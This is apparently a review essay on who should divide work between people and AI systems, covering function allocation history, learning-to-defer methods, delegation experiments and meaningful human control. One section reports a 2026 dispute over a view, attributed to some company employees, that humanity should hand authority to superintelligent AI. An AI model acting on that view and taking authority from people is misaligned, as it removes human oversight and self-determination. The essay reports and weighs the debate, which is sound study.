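# Whether AI systems or humans should decide the division of labor between them

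## What it means to decide the division of labor

When people and AI systems work through the same stream of cases, a person or a machine has to decide which of them takes each case. That decision is separate from handling the case. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem, which they call function allocation, since the early 1950s, at first for air traffic control. It now arises wherever an organization uses an AI model alongside its staff.

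Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 car-insurance claims in a week. It has a model that can approve or refuse claims by itself and five clerks who can each settle 40 claims a week, so the clerks can take at most 200. Claim 417 is for a dented door and comes with a blurry photograph. Either the model or a clerk could settle it, and that choice could be made in several ways. A clerk may have picked the claim from the queue, a supervisor may have assigned it, or the model may have passed it on because the photograph was poor. We can also ask who wrote the rule behind that decision, if there is one, and who can override the result by taking the claim back from the model or switching off the routing altogether.

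These four questions are easy to confuse, and knowing that "a human is in the loop" isn't enough to answer any of them. The share of the work that a machine does is also a poor guide to who allocates it. In one office, the clerks settle every injury claim, but the model decides which claims count as injury claims. In another, the model settles 950 of the 1,000 claims, but a clerk glanced at each of those and chose to hand it over.

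Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, make similar distinctions for research teams. They separate the activity, the actor who performs it and the authority to decide about it, and they treat reassigning work as another action that somebody must have authority over. They also warn that formal authority and real influence can differ. A supervisor at the insurer might sign off the routing list every morning with only the model's scores to go on. The supervisor would then have formal authority over the allocation, but the model would in practice determine it, unless the supervisor could look into the claims, ask for further checks and send some claims elsewhere.

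### The terms, in one claims office

Allocation means deciding who does which piece of work. The allocator is the person or system that decides, such as a supervisor handing out the morning's claims or a model that passes a claim to a clerk. Per-item routing allocates each case separately as it arrives. An allocation policy is the general rule behind the routing, for example "every injury claim goes to a clerk, and so does every claim on which the model's confidence is below 80 percent." Different parties can set the policy and do the routing. The head of claims may write the policy and never open a claim, while the model routes 1,000 claims a week under it and cannot change the threshold.

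Either a person or the AI can decide, case by case, what to delegate to the other. In human-to-AI delegation, a clerk might open an insurance claim, see a routine windshield replacement and send it to the model. In AI-to-human delegation, which some papers call inversion or deferral, the model might process the windshield claim itself and send a suspected fraud to a clerk.

A good allocator can improve results only where the parties are complementary, meaning that each gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. Suppose the model would settle 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly on its own, and the clerks, if they had time for all of them, would settle 880. If both would be right on 810 claims and both wrong on 30, that leaves 90 that only the model would get right and 70 that only the clerks would. With the abilities of the model and the clerks held fixed, the result depends on how the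 claims are allocated. An allocator that always picked the right party would get 970 claims right and would need to send the clerks only those 70. Assigning each claim by coin toss would get about 890 right (leaving aside the clerks' hours), which is worse than letting the model do everything. An allocator that picked the wrong party whenever only one was right would get 810.

No real allocator can know in advance which claims those 70 are. It has to rely on signs, usually the model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it reports 60 percent confidence on each of 200 claims, for example, it should be right on about 120 of them. Suppose it is, and it also gets 780 of the other 800 right. Sending the 200 doubtful claims to the clerks fills their week exactly. If the clerks settle 170 of them correctly, the office gets 950 claims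 right, which is 50 more than the model alone and 20 short of the ideal.

The last 20 claims are the hard ones. On some, the model was doubtful but right, and the clerk who got them was wrong. On the others, the model was confident but wrong, and a clerk would have caught the error. A better threshold might recover a few, but recovering all of them would take more metaknowledge (knowledge of what one can and cannot do) than the model's calibration supplies. A clerk who has never handled a truck accident, and who says so and passes the claim on, has metaknowledge. Recovering all the claims would also require knowing the other party's abilities. A model's 60 percent confidence can be perfectly accurate and still not show whether the clerk on duty would do better.

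### From a fixed list to work that changes hands

The early answers left no room for any of this, because they assigned whole functions once, at the design stage. Ten psychologists working under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) for the board planning the future American air traffic system. They asked "What should men do and what should machines do?" and answered with a comparison that later writers call the Fitts list. They judged that people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at fast and forceful responses, routine repetition, brief storage followed by complete erasure, deduction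 and calculation, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list assigns each function permanently to whichever side does it better.

The 1951 report was more careful than that reading suggests. It cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. It also expressed doubts about an arrangement that many designers have since adopted, in which the machine does the work and a person watches for trouble. The report said that people grow bored and inattentive on long, quiet watches, and that a controller can't make sensible decisions in an emergency without knowing what the traffic was doing in the minutes before it. It recommended that machines monitor people instead. The foreword conceded that readers might well dispute this, and called for experiments to settle it.

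Fitts came to think little of his list. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote his 1962 verdict that the effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading." They defend the list as a fair approximation of what engineers do, which is to automate a function when the machine is better at it and otherwise leave it alone. But they grant that not all eleven statements still hold. Those about human strengths have aged worst, since the list credits inductive reasoning to humans and machine learning is a form of it. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper about the control rooms of new reactors, suggest that the two-column comparison may have no role in future decisions, because machines now match or beat people at tasks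 that once seemed uniquely human. The allocation would then have to depend on the context.

Researchers had already described automation in levels rather than as a choice between person and machine. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978 runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out that one system can have a different level for each of four classes of function (acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out). The insurer's software might fetch the police report and estimate the repair bill with no human help, propose a payment that a clerk must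 approve, and then transfer the money automatically. These levels describe how much the machine does, but a designer still had to choose them.

That changed with systems that could reassign work while running. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, dates the idea to a 1974 University of Illinois project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The investigators found that pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They also noticed that either could do many of the tasks acceptably, so there was little reason to assign those tasks permanently to one of them. Airliners already worked this way in part. Pilots usually handle both the lateral and vertical flight path at takeoff, often give both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the landing. It would be impractical to assign either function to the pilot or the automation for the whole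 flight.

If control can pass between human and machine during operation, one of them has to decide when. Inagaki calls the question of who decides one of the most crucial in the field. Letting the computer decide may conflict with the principle that the human keeps final authority over the automation. Inagaki also thought that argument alone would never resolve the question, and called for mathematical models, simulations and experiments. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, distinguishes "allocation authority" from the level of automation. Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, call automation adaptable when the user starts the change and adaptive when the machine does.

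### Agents that divide the work themselves

In the cockpit and the claims office, the functions or cases exist before anyone allocates them. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, create tasks as they allocate them. If the insurer tells an agent to settle the week's claims by Friday, the agent might group the claims by repair shop, set a second agent to search for duplicates, ask a clerk to telephone a witness, and stop to ask the head of claims whether an old policy covers hail. The telephone call was not on any list of tasks, so the agent created that task and allocated it at the same time. The agent also allocated work when it stopped to ask about the hail, and each time it decided to continue without asking. A policy that sorts claims by the model's confidence gives no guidance on these decisions.

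*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for delegation among humans and AI agents. It considers cases in which a human delegates to an AI agent, an agent delegates to another agent, or an agent delegates to a human. Most of the literature concerns the first case, but the paper treats the other two as just as relevant. As an example of machines already delegating to humans, it points to ride-hailing and logistics companies, whose software allocates and sequences the work of drivers and couriers. It also cites a growing body of research that links such systems to stress and worse jobs.

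In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, a delegator, which may be a person or an agent, splits the project until each piece is small and definite enough for someone to check the result, for instance with an automated test. It reserves some pieces for people, because no agent is reliable enough or available, or because the field requires human judgment, but it has to weigh this against people being slower and costing more. Tomašev and colleagues favor assigning tasks through a market in which agents and people bid, with terms that fix how much autonomy the winner gets and who monitors progress. If the work goes badly, the delegator can reassign it partway through. They would skip this procedure for very small tasks, since negotiating and checking could take more effort than the task is worth.

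Under this scheme, a person can give an agent the job of finding subtasks and assigning them to others, and so delegate "the act of delegation itself." The head of claims would then choose neither the clerk nor the rule that picks the clerk. The scheme also classifies tasks by how far they can be undone, and calls for stricter limits on authority over irreversible ones, such as a financial trade or the deletion of a database. A clerk can withdraw a draft letter at any time, but a right to overrule the agent is much less useful once the money has left the account.

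The framework also gives a delegating AI agent a difficult job, because the agent needs to understand its own abilities and those of the people and other agents around it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

### Three positions

There are three main views of who should decide the division of labor. The first is that the AI should allocate each case, since in some experiments it has done so better than the people involved. The second is that people should decide for themselves what goes to the AI. The third, a middle position, is that people should set the allocation policy, including its thresholds and exclusions, and the AI should route each case under that policy.

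Part of the disagreement is over who would allocate better. That depends on whether AI systems can predict their own errors, and on how much managers know about their staff and cases that no database records. The rest of the disagreement would remain even if AI systems were clearly better at allocating. People may work differently when a machine assigns their cases. Somebody has to be accountable when a claim goes to the wrong person, and the law may determine who that is and what a machine may assign in the first place. Clerks who see only the claims that are difficult for the model may lose their skill with ordinary ones. They may also lose their sense of the full range of claims, which they would need in order to notice that the routing had gone wrong. When the AI systems are agents, people may also no longer be able to predict the errors, and it is not obvious how to write a sensible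 policy for mistakes they can't foresee.

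## The case for letting the machine allocate

Unlike older machines, an AI model can help decide which work it should do. A model that settles insurance claims can also estimate, for each claim, how likely it is to be wrong and how likely a clerk is to be wrong. If it makes both estimates well, it can route each claim to whoever is likelier to get it right. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) that AI researchers had neglected these estimates while working on better predictions, and that improving them might now bring larger gains. The case for letting the machine allocate is much stronger if people are bad at deciding who should do what, as a series of experiments with online workers suggests.

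### The deferral rule

The routing rule has three steps. The machine estimates the chance that it would get the case right itself. It then estimates the chance that the person would. The case goes to the person if the second figure is at least as high as the first. With M(x) for the machine's chance on case x and H(x) for the person's, the person gets the case when

H(x) ≥ M(x)

Mozannar and Sontag proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that no other rule using the same information makes fewer errors on average, as long as all errors are equally bad. The person may know things that the machine doesn't. For instance, a clerk can telephone the garage, and H(x) includes whatever the call adds. The machine only has to use the features of the claim it does have to predict how often a clerk gets such claims right.

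A fixed confidence threshold of 80 percent is the same rule with H(x) set to 80 percent for every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's expected loss is the same for every case, and they named the general version learning to defer. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on a form without pigment. A threshold would send these uncertain cases to the doctor even if the doctor were worse at spotting this form and the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. By the same reasoning, they argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

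Six claims, with invented figures, show how far the two rules can differ.

| Claim | Model's chance of being right | Clerk's chance of being right | Gain from sending it to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked windshield | 98% | 90% | −8 points |
| Dented door, blurry photograph | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Hail damage under an old policy | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Truck accident | 55% | 40% | −15 points |
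| Possibly staged collision | 75% | 90% | +15 points |
| Stolen car | 92% | 60% | −32 points |

The insurer can expect 4.50 correct decisions if the model settles all six claims and 4.45 if the clerks do. The deferral rule raises the expected total to 5.00 by sending the clerks the blurry photograph, the hail damage and the possible fraud. An 80 percent threshold also sends them the truck accident because the model is unsure about it, without accounting for the clerks' even lower accuracy on truck accidents. This reduces the total to 4.85.

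If the clerks have time for only two of the six, the model should rank the claims by expected gain and send the top two, the blurry photograph and the possible fraud, for a total of 4.90. If they have time for only one, it should send the photograph, for a total of 4.75. An allocator that picked the claim with the lowest model confidence would send the truck accident instead and total 4.35, less than the model achieves without clerks. Ranking by gain works like subtracting a fixed penalty for each referral, which Mozannar and Sontag include in their method. With a penalty of 12 points per claim, only the photograph and the possible fraud are still worth sending.

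In Raghu and colleagues' version, a person's chance of error also depends on how much attention the case gets. When the model takes over the easy cases, people have more time for the others, so the allocator should include that extra time when it calculates each gain. The researchers tested this on photographs of the retina used to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. The doctors were wrong on about 5.5 percent of the images and the algorithm on about 4 percent. The best division between them lowered the error to about 3.5 percent, which was better than automating everything.

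Raghu and colleagues found two reasons for the improvement. First, the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 percent of the images, while doctors were less likely to err than it was on about 5 percent. Second, doctors used the time saved on the easy images to give additional opinions on the rest, so part of the gain came from having several doctors look at the same photograph. Even the crudest method, ranking images by the algorithm's own uncertainty, beat both full automation and spreading the doctors' effort evenly. Ranking by true error rates, which nobody could have known in advance, did much better than ranking by predicted error rates, so better estimates would have improved the results further with the same doctors and diagnostic model.

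### Training a model to defer

A classifier scores each possible answer, which gives a rough estimate of M(x). Neural networks tend to be badly calibrated, so Raghu and colleagues had to correct these scores. H(x) has to be estimated from records of what people decided in cases where the right answer later became known. The obvious method is to train one model on the task, train another to predict when the person is right, and compare their outputs.

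Mozannar and Sontag proposed training both parts together. They treat "send this to the expert" as one more possible answer, so a network that chooses among ten labels gets an eleventh output. For each training example they minimize

−log q(correct answer) − e · log q(defer)

where q is the probability that the network assigns to an output, and e is 1 if the expert was right on that example and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes the network toward the correct answer. The second pushes it toward deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right, so the network comes to defer on the kinds of cases that the expert handles well. They proved that the exact minimum of this quantity, over all possible functions, reproduces the deferral rule.

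Joint training helps most when data are scarce or the network is small, because the network can leave the expert's strong cases to the expert and concentrate on the others. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who recognized five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, their method got 70.1 percent right, against 62.3 percent for two separate models. In a more realistic test, they drew the expert's answers from labels real people had given the images, and this simulated expert was right 95.2 percent of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3 percent. Its network classified about half of the images and got 99.2 percent of those right. The two separate models reached 95.1 percent, no better than leaving every image to the expert. So even an optimal rule may bring no gain if the estimates behind it are poor.

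A person's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. In the paper's system, H(x) depends on the time as well as the case. The model uses the person's recent record of right and wrong answers and can send fewer cases to someone whose accuracy is falling. It did better than ordinary learning to defer at classifying everyday images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech, though all the experts were simulated. But the model can observe a person's accuracy only on the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that the radiologist has recovered.

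### Who delegates better

None of this proves that people would allocate worse, since they could follow much the same rule, keeping the cases they know the answer to and handing over the rest. Handing those over can do no harm, because their own answers would have been wrong anyway. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can do this, and compared them with an AI that delegates to people.

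For their first study, in August 2018, the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, picked one of ten labels for each, and earned five cents per correct answer. The AI was Inception v3, an image classifier published in 2016. One group of 149 people worked alone. Another group of 154 could also press a button to hand an image to the AI. The researchers told this group how accurate the AI was and paid them the same rate for its correct answers, but never showed them its answers.

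For AI-to-human delegation, Fügener and colleagues paired the AI with each of the remaining 146 people. The AI kept an image if its confidence in its best answer was at least 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone. Otherwise, the person's answer counted. This is the fixed-threshold rule. It uses the average human accuracy for every image, so it is cruder than the allocator the learning-to-defer researchers had in mind.

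The AI alone got 77.0 percent of the images right, and people alone got 71.7 percent. People who could delegate to the AI reached 74.0 percent, which was below the AI alone and not reliably above people alone. When the AI used a simple threshold to delegate to people, accuracy rose to 87.0 percent. An allocator that always picked whichever party was right would have reached 89.9 percent, so the threshold achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over the AI alone. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, so the benefit did not depend on a few talented participants.

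Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations for the poor human delegation. People might not know a good strategy, be reluctant to use the AI, or lack metaknowledge and so misjudge which images they could classify. The researchers designed a second study, with 453 new participants, to tell these apart. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. A baseline group received no advice and got 74.8 percent right. A second group was advised to hand over to the AI every image they rated below 4, and got 76.7 percent. For a third group, the software applied that rule automatically, and accuracy was 77.5 percent.

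The two groups given advice delegated about 34 percent of the images, compared with 13 percent for the baseline group. But accuracy hardly changed. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and neither group with a strategy did reliably better than the AI alone. People were evidently willing to delegate and able to follow a rule, which leaves the third explanation.

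According to their certainty ratings, people in all three groups delegated the images they felt unsure about. On the 59 easier images, which at least 70 percent of unaided people had classified correctly, average certainty rose with the share of people who got the image right. On the 41 harder images, people were about as certain, on average, of images that hardly anyone could classify as of images that most people could. Their delegation of hard images was therefore close to random, although these were the images on which good delegation mattered most.

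This diagnosis needs some qualification, because it comes from averages for each image. A participant's certainty was related to the accuracy of that participant's answers. In the baseline group, people were right on 43 percent of the images that they kept and rated 1, and on 52, 68 and 87 percent of those that they rated 2, 3 and 4. The rule also treated ratings of 1, 2 and 3 alike, while the AI could use a continuous score. Fügener and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that some people in the third group reported full certainty just to stop the software from taking an image away. The results are good evidence that these participants judged their own accuracy less well than a calibrated classifier estimated its own, but weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that people can't assess their own abilities.

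In the third study, feedback made no significant difference to accuracy or delegation. The 141 of 289 participants who saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image were right 54.4 percent of the time, against 53.4 percent without feedback, and delegated 12.4 percent of the images, against 12.0 percent. The median participant in either group delegated only one image out of 100, though the AI would have been right far more often. The study took place in February 2021, when Mechanical Turk workers were performing unusually badly, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to carelessness during the pandemic. Carelessness might explain the low delegation just as well as a lack of metaknowledge does.

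The fourth study lowered the images' resolution to test whether the AI could still delegate well outside its training conditions. The AI's accuracy fell from 77 to 54 percent. People alone got 48.1 percent right, and people who could delegate got 51.2 percent. Simulated AI-to-human delegation reached about 63 percent at the best threshold, 50 percent, and beat both people and the AI working alone at every threshold below 95 percent. This is perhaps the most useful follow-up for the first position, because it means that an allocator can be quite bad at the task and still add value, provided its confidence falls when its accuracy does.

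### What the simulation left out

These studies only simulated allocation by a machine. The 146 people in the AI-to-human condition classified all 100 images, just like the people who worked alone, and Fügener and colleagues worked out afterwards which of their answers would have counted. The participants didn't know about the allocation. They also saw the easy images along with the hard ones, whereas an office clerk would see only the cases the model had passed on.

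Work on learning to defer usually assumes that a person's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample. It first shows that models tend to defer cases from whichever class was rare in their training data. On a set of chest X-rays, three standard methods deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the rarer class when people were to receive only a tenth of all cases. A person can then receive a long run of cases with the same answer.

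Pesenti and colleagues tested how this affects people by having 226 participants each classify 150 galaxy images, all deferred by a model, as smooth or non-smooth. Some participants got an even mix, and others got mostly one kind. The second group made more errors on the kind they saw most often, whichever kind that was. Pesenti and colleagues think these participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after repeating them many times, as students do when the answer to five exam questions in a row is "B". H(x) would then depend partly on the routing itself, and an allocator that learned it from people working through ordinary cases would overestimate how much people would help with deferred ones. Delegation can also have good effects. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people who received cases a model had actually deferred felt more capable and more satisfied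 with the task.

Another limit is that the researchers set the AI's threshold from the measured accuracy of 149 people on the same 100 images. An insurer seldom has such figures, and it may take years to learn whether a clerk was right to refuse a disputed claim. However, the threshold did not have to be exact, since any value between 65 and 81 percent would have kept accuracy above 84 percent in the first study. The choice of AI is a more serious limit. Inception v3 was trained on the same collection that supplied the test images, and its scores were very well calibrated on them, with an average confidence of 76.9 percent and 77 correct answers. It was also a classifier with a fixed list of labels, and these results don't guarantee that a language model's stated confidence would be as dependable.

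Sending each case to either the machine or a person also limits accuracy. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which the machine has one piece of information and the expert has another. Each alone is right half the time, so every allocation is also right half the time, but a predictor that uses both pieces does better. The best arrangement may therefore include some cases that people and AI handle jointly. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) modeled the division of labor with limited human effort and checked the model against data from people who classified images with and without AI support. In the best arrangements, the AI handled the relatively easy images alone, people handled the relatively difficult ones alone, and the two worked together where their abilities were similar. An allocator would still have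 to decide which images belonged in each group.

Later experiments tested whether people can learn to delegate better. *Enhancing AI Use* reports that showing people only the AI's certainty before they chose, or only its actual result afterwards, did not help and sometimes hurt. When people saw both, they delegated more often and chose better cases to delegate, and combined performance improved. This is consistent with the failure of feedback in the third Fügener study, where people saw only results.

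Explaining how an AI works can also help people judge their own abilities. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 149 German real estate agents, who predicted apartment prices, and 200 finance and insurance professionals, who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Some participants worked with a "black box" AI, while others first saw which features the AI relied on and how. Those who saw this information judged their own abilities more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own, and seeing the difference seems to have made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer who learns that the AI relies heavily on whether an applicant is a new client may start to doubt their own judgment of new clients and hand those cases to the AI.

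These results suggest that poor metaknowledge is not a fixed human limitation. They don't show that people would allocate work as well as a machine, because von Zahn and colleagues had no condition in which the AI delegated. The 13-point gap in the first Fügener study is therefore still a reason to let a well-calibrated model allocate cases of this kind, though the gap may shrink once people know more about the AI or work only on the cases it sends them.

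The researchers who measured that gap were uneasy about letting AI allocate work. In their article, they suggest that an allocating AI could be more like an assistant than a boss, handling routine work and leaving people the interesting cases. But in *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they call such arrangements "a looming threat" in the short term and ask whether we want to live in a society where computers make the decisions and turn to people only when uncertain. They expect economic pressure to push firms that way as AI improves, with exceptions for some critical medical and perhaps legal decisions. They recommend teaching people to delegate, so that people can keep control over how the work is divided.

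## The case for keeping allocation in human hands

Fügener and colleagues recommend teaching people to delegate, which is worthwhile only if there is a reason to leave the choice with people. Advocates of human allocation give three reasons. First, whoever allocates work decides what gets human attention, and advocates think people should make that decision. Second, operators may be more active and confident when they choose what to hand to the automation. Third, people might delegate much better if they knew more about the AI, in which case their poor results in experiments would not justify taking the choice away from them.

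### Authority over what gets human attention

The deferral rule treats all errors as equally bad. If a clerk would add ten points of accuracy on both a claim for a scratched bumper and a claim from a nurse who can't get to work without her car, the rule ranks the two claims equally. The insurer could weight errors differently, but somebody has to choose the weights, and past claim records don't contain them. Some reasons for human attention have nothing to do with errors. A widow who claims for the car in which her husband died may be owed a conversation with a person, even if the model would settle her claim correctly. An allocator that only minimized errors wouldn't take that into account.

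A relevant principle, meaningful human control, came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. It holds that humans rather than computers should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed the principle into an account that also covers civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person can be in the loop without having meaningful control. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on, for example, has too little information and too few options to control much. Even someone with real influence over the outcome may not understand what the system can do, or may be unable to respond properly under pressure.

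Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and human moral reasons, and would have behaved differently if these had been different. Good results alone don't satisfy this condition. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A claims router could fail in the same way. Suppose the head of claims wants a person to handle every claim that involves a death. The router sends those claims to clerks, but only because the model has low confidence in its predictions about them. After the next update, its confidence on fatal accidents may be high enough that the router stops sending those claims to clerks.

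The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Airline pilots normally defer to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will allow the right response. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who adopts a router without asking how it treats fatal accidents is responsible for where those claims go, though people may blame someone else. The router's designers have a duty to make such a check possible.

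This account gives only limited support to human allocation, because the system doesn't have to follow its operator's reasons. It can follow those of its designers, or of legislators and policy-makers, however many layers of software lie in between. A machine could therefore route every claim and remain under meaningful human control, provided its routing served the ends that people had chosen. The argument that a person should choose case by case also requires that people can't write down all their reasons in advance. A policy may cover fatal accidents but not a claimant who mentions in passing that she is about to lose her home. How often that happens, and how often a person would notice, are empirical questions. But the claim that people should decide the ends doesn't depend on how accurate people or machines are.

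European employers' associations and trade unions adopted a similar principle for ordinary workplaces. Their framework agreement on digitalisation, signed in June 2020, includes a "human in control" principle, under which people should keep control over machines and AI at work. A supervisor who hands out claims one by one would satisfy that wording, but so, arguably, would one who sets the rules for a router and can switch it off. (What the law requires is a separate question.)

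Surveys suggest that many people want this kind of control. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from booking travel to supporting someone in distress. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel than matters of health or professional work. In their written answers, many were happy for the agent to do much of a task as long as they kept some involvement, oversight or the final decision. The paper also cites an audit of 844 occupational tasks. For nearly half of them, workers wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary. These preferences concern imagined or general arrangements, and people who want the final decision on a task may not want to decide which tasks go to the AI.

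### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of the same question. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, these employees believed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, an argument that resembles the case for machine allocation.

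Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn things over to AI. In November 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research groups and "ordering humans" or other AI systems around. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

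Rival executives had been arguing against Anthropic's position without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him saying that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He opposed AI governing society but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would still slow or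 stop some uses to limit job disruption or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems by itself. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

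Amodei distinguishes between completing tasks and governing society, and allocation falls between the two. A model completes a task when it settles a claim, but when it decides which claims five clerks will work on this week, it is directing people, like the AI research leader he imagined in 2024, though it is hardly governing society.

Castro reports that Amodei also compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. Even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, Amodei said, that would not justify giving up self-determination. This is the purest form of the authority argument, because he objects even if the machine would decide better. It is much less persuasive in a claims office, where the clerks don't govern themselves and a supervisor already tells them what to do. The argument has very little force for windshield claims, but it has more where the public has a stake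 in the allocation, for example when it determines which applicants for a state benefit get to see a person.

### Who should switch the automation

Engineers have studied the second argument for decades by comparing adaptive automation, in which the system changes the division of tasks, with adaptable automation, in which the operator does. In a report for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins list poor task performance and high operator workload as typical triggers for adaptive systems. These systems are attractive because an overwhelmed operator may be too busy to ask for help. However, a system that changes its own role also changes the operator's job, perhaps at a bad moment, and the operator then has to work out who is doing what.

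In *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, a 2022 review in the journal *Human Factors*, Gloria Calhoun favors letting the operator decide how to divide the work. This doesn't require people to do more by hand. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that good designs can combine high levels of human control and automation.

*A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of environmental stress* (Sauer, Kao and Wastell, 2012) compared letting people set the level of automation with letting the system set it. The researchers trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated industrial process and then tested them for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise. One group changed the level of automation themselves. The system changed it for the other two groups, in response to events for one and to the operator's performance for the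 other. No group clearly performed best, but the people who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose own performance triggered the changes reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. With only about a dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in performance, so it supports human control mainly for its effects on how people work and feel.

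However, deciding when to hand a task to the machine is itself work. In *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) had people monitor gauges, manage resources and keep a target on track. In one experiment, the system used participants' brain signals to decide when to take over the tracking. In another, participants decided for themselves, and they reported a higher workload and managed resources less well. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, also found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Trust was healthier when users could see why the system had changed and could quickly override it, while unexplained or badly timed switching could erode trust and make it harder to retain skills.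 These results favor letting the system initiate changes in who does what, as long as people can reverse them.

Having a choice also doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that operators used automation more accurately when it showed them more information about itself, but that letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting. This is only indirect evidence, because the operators were choosing how much information to see rather than who does the work.

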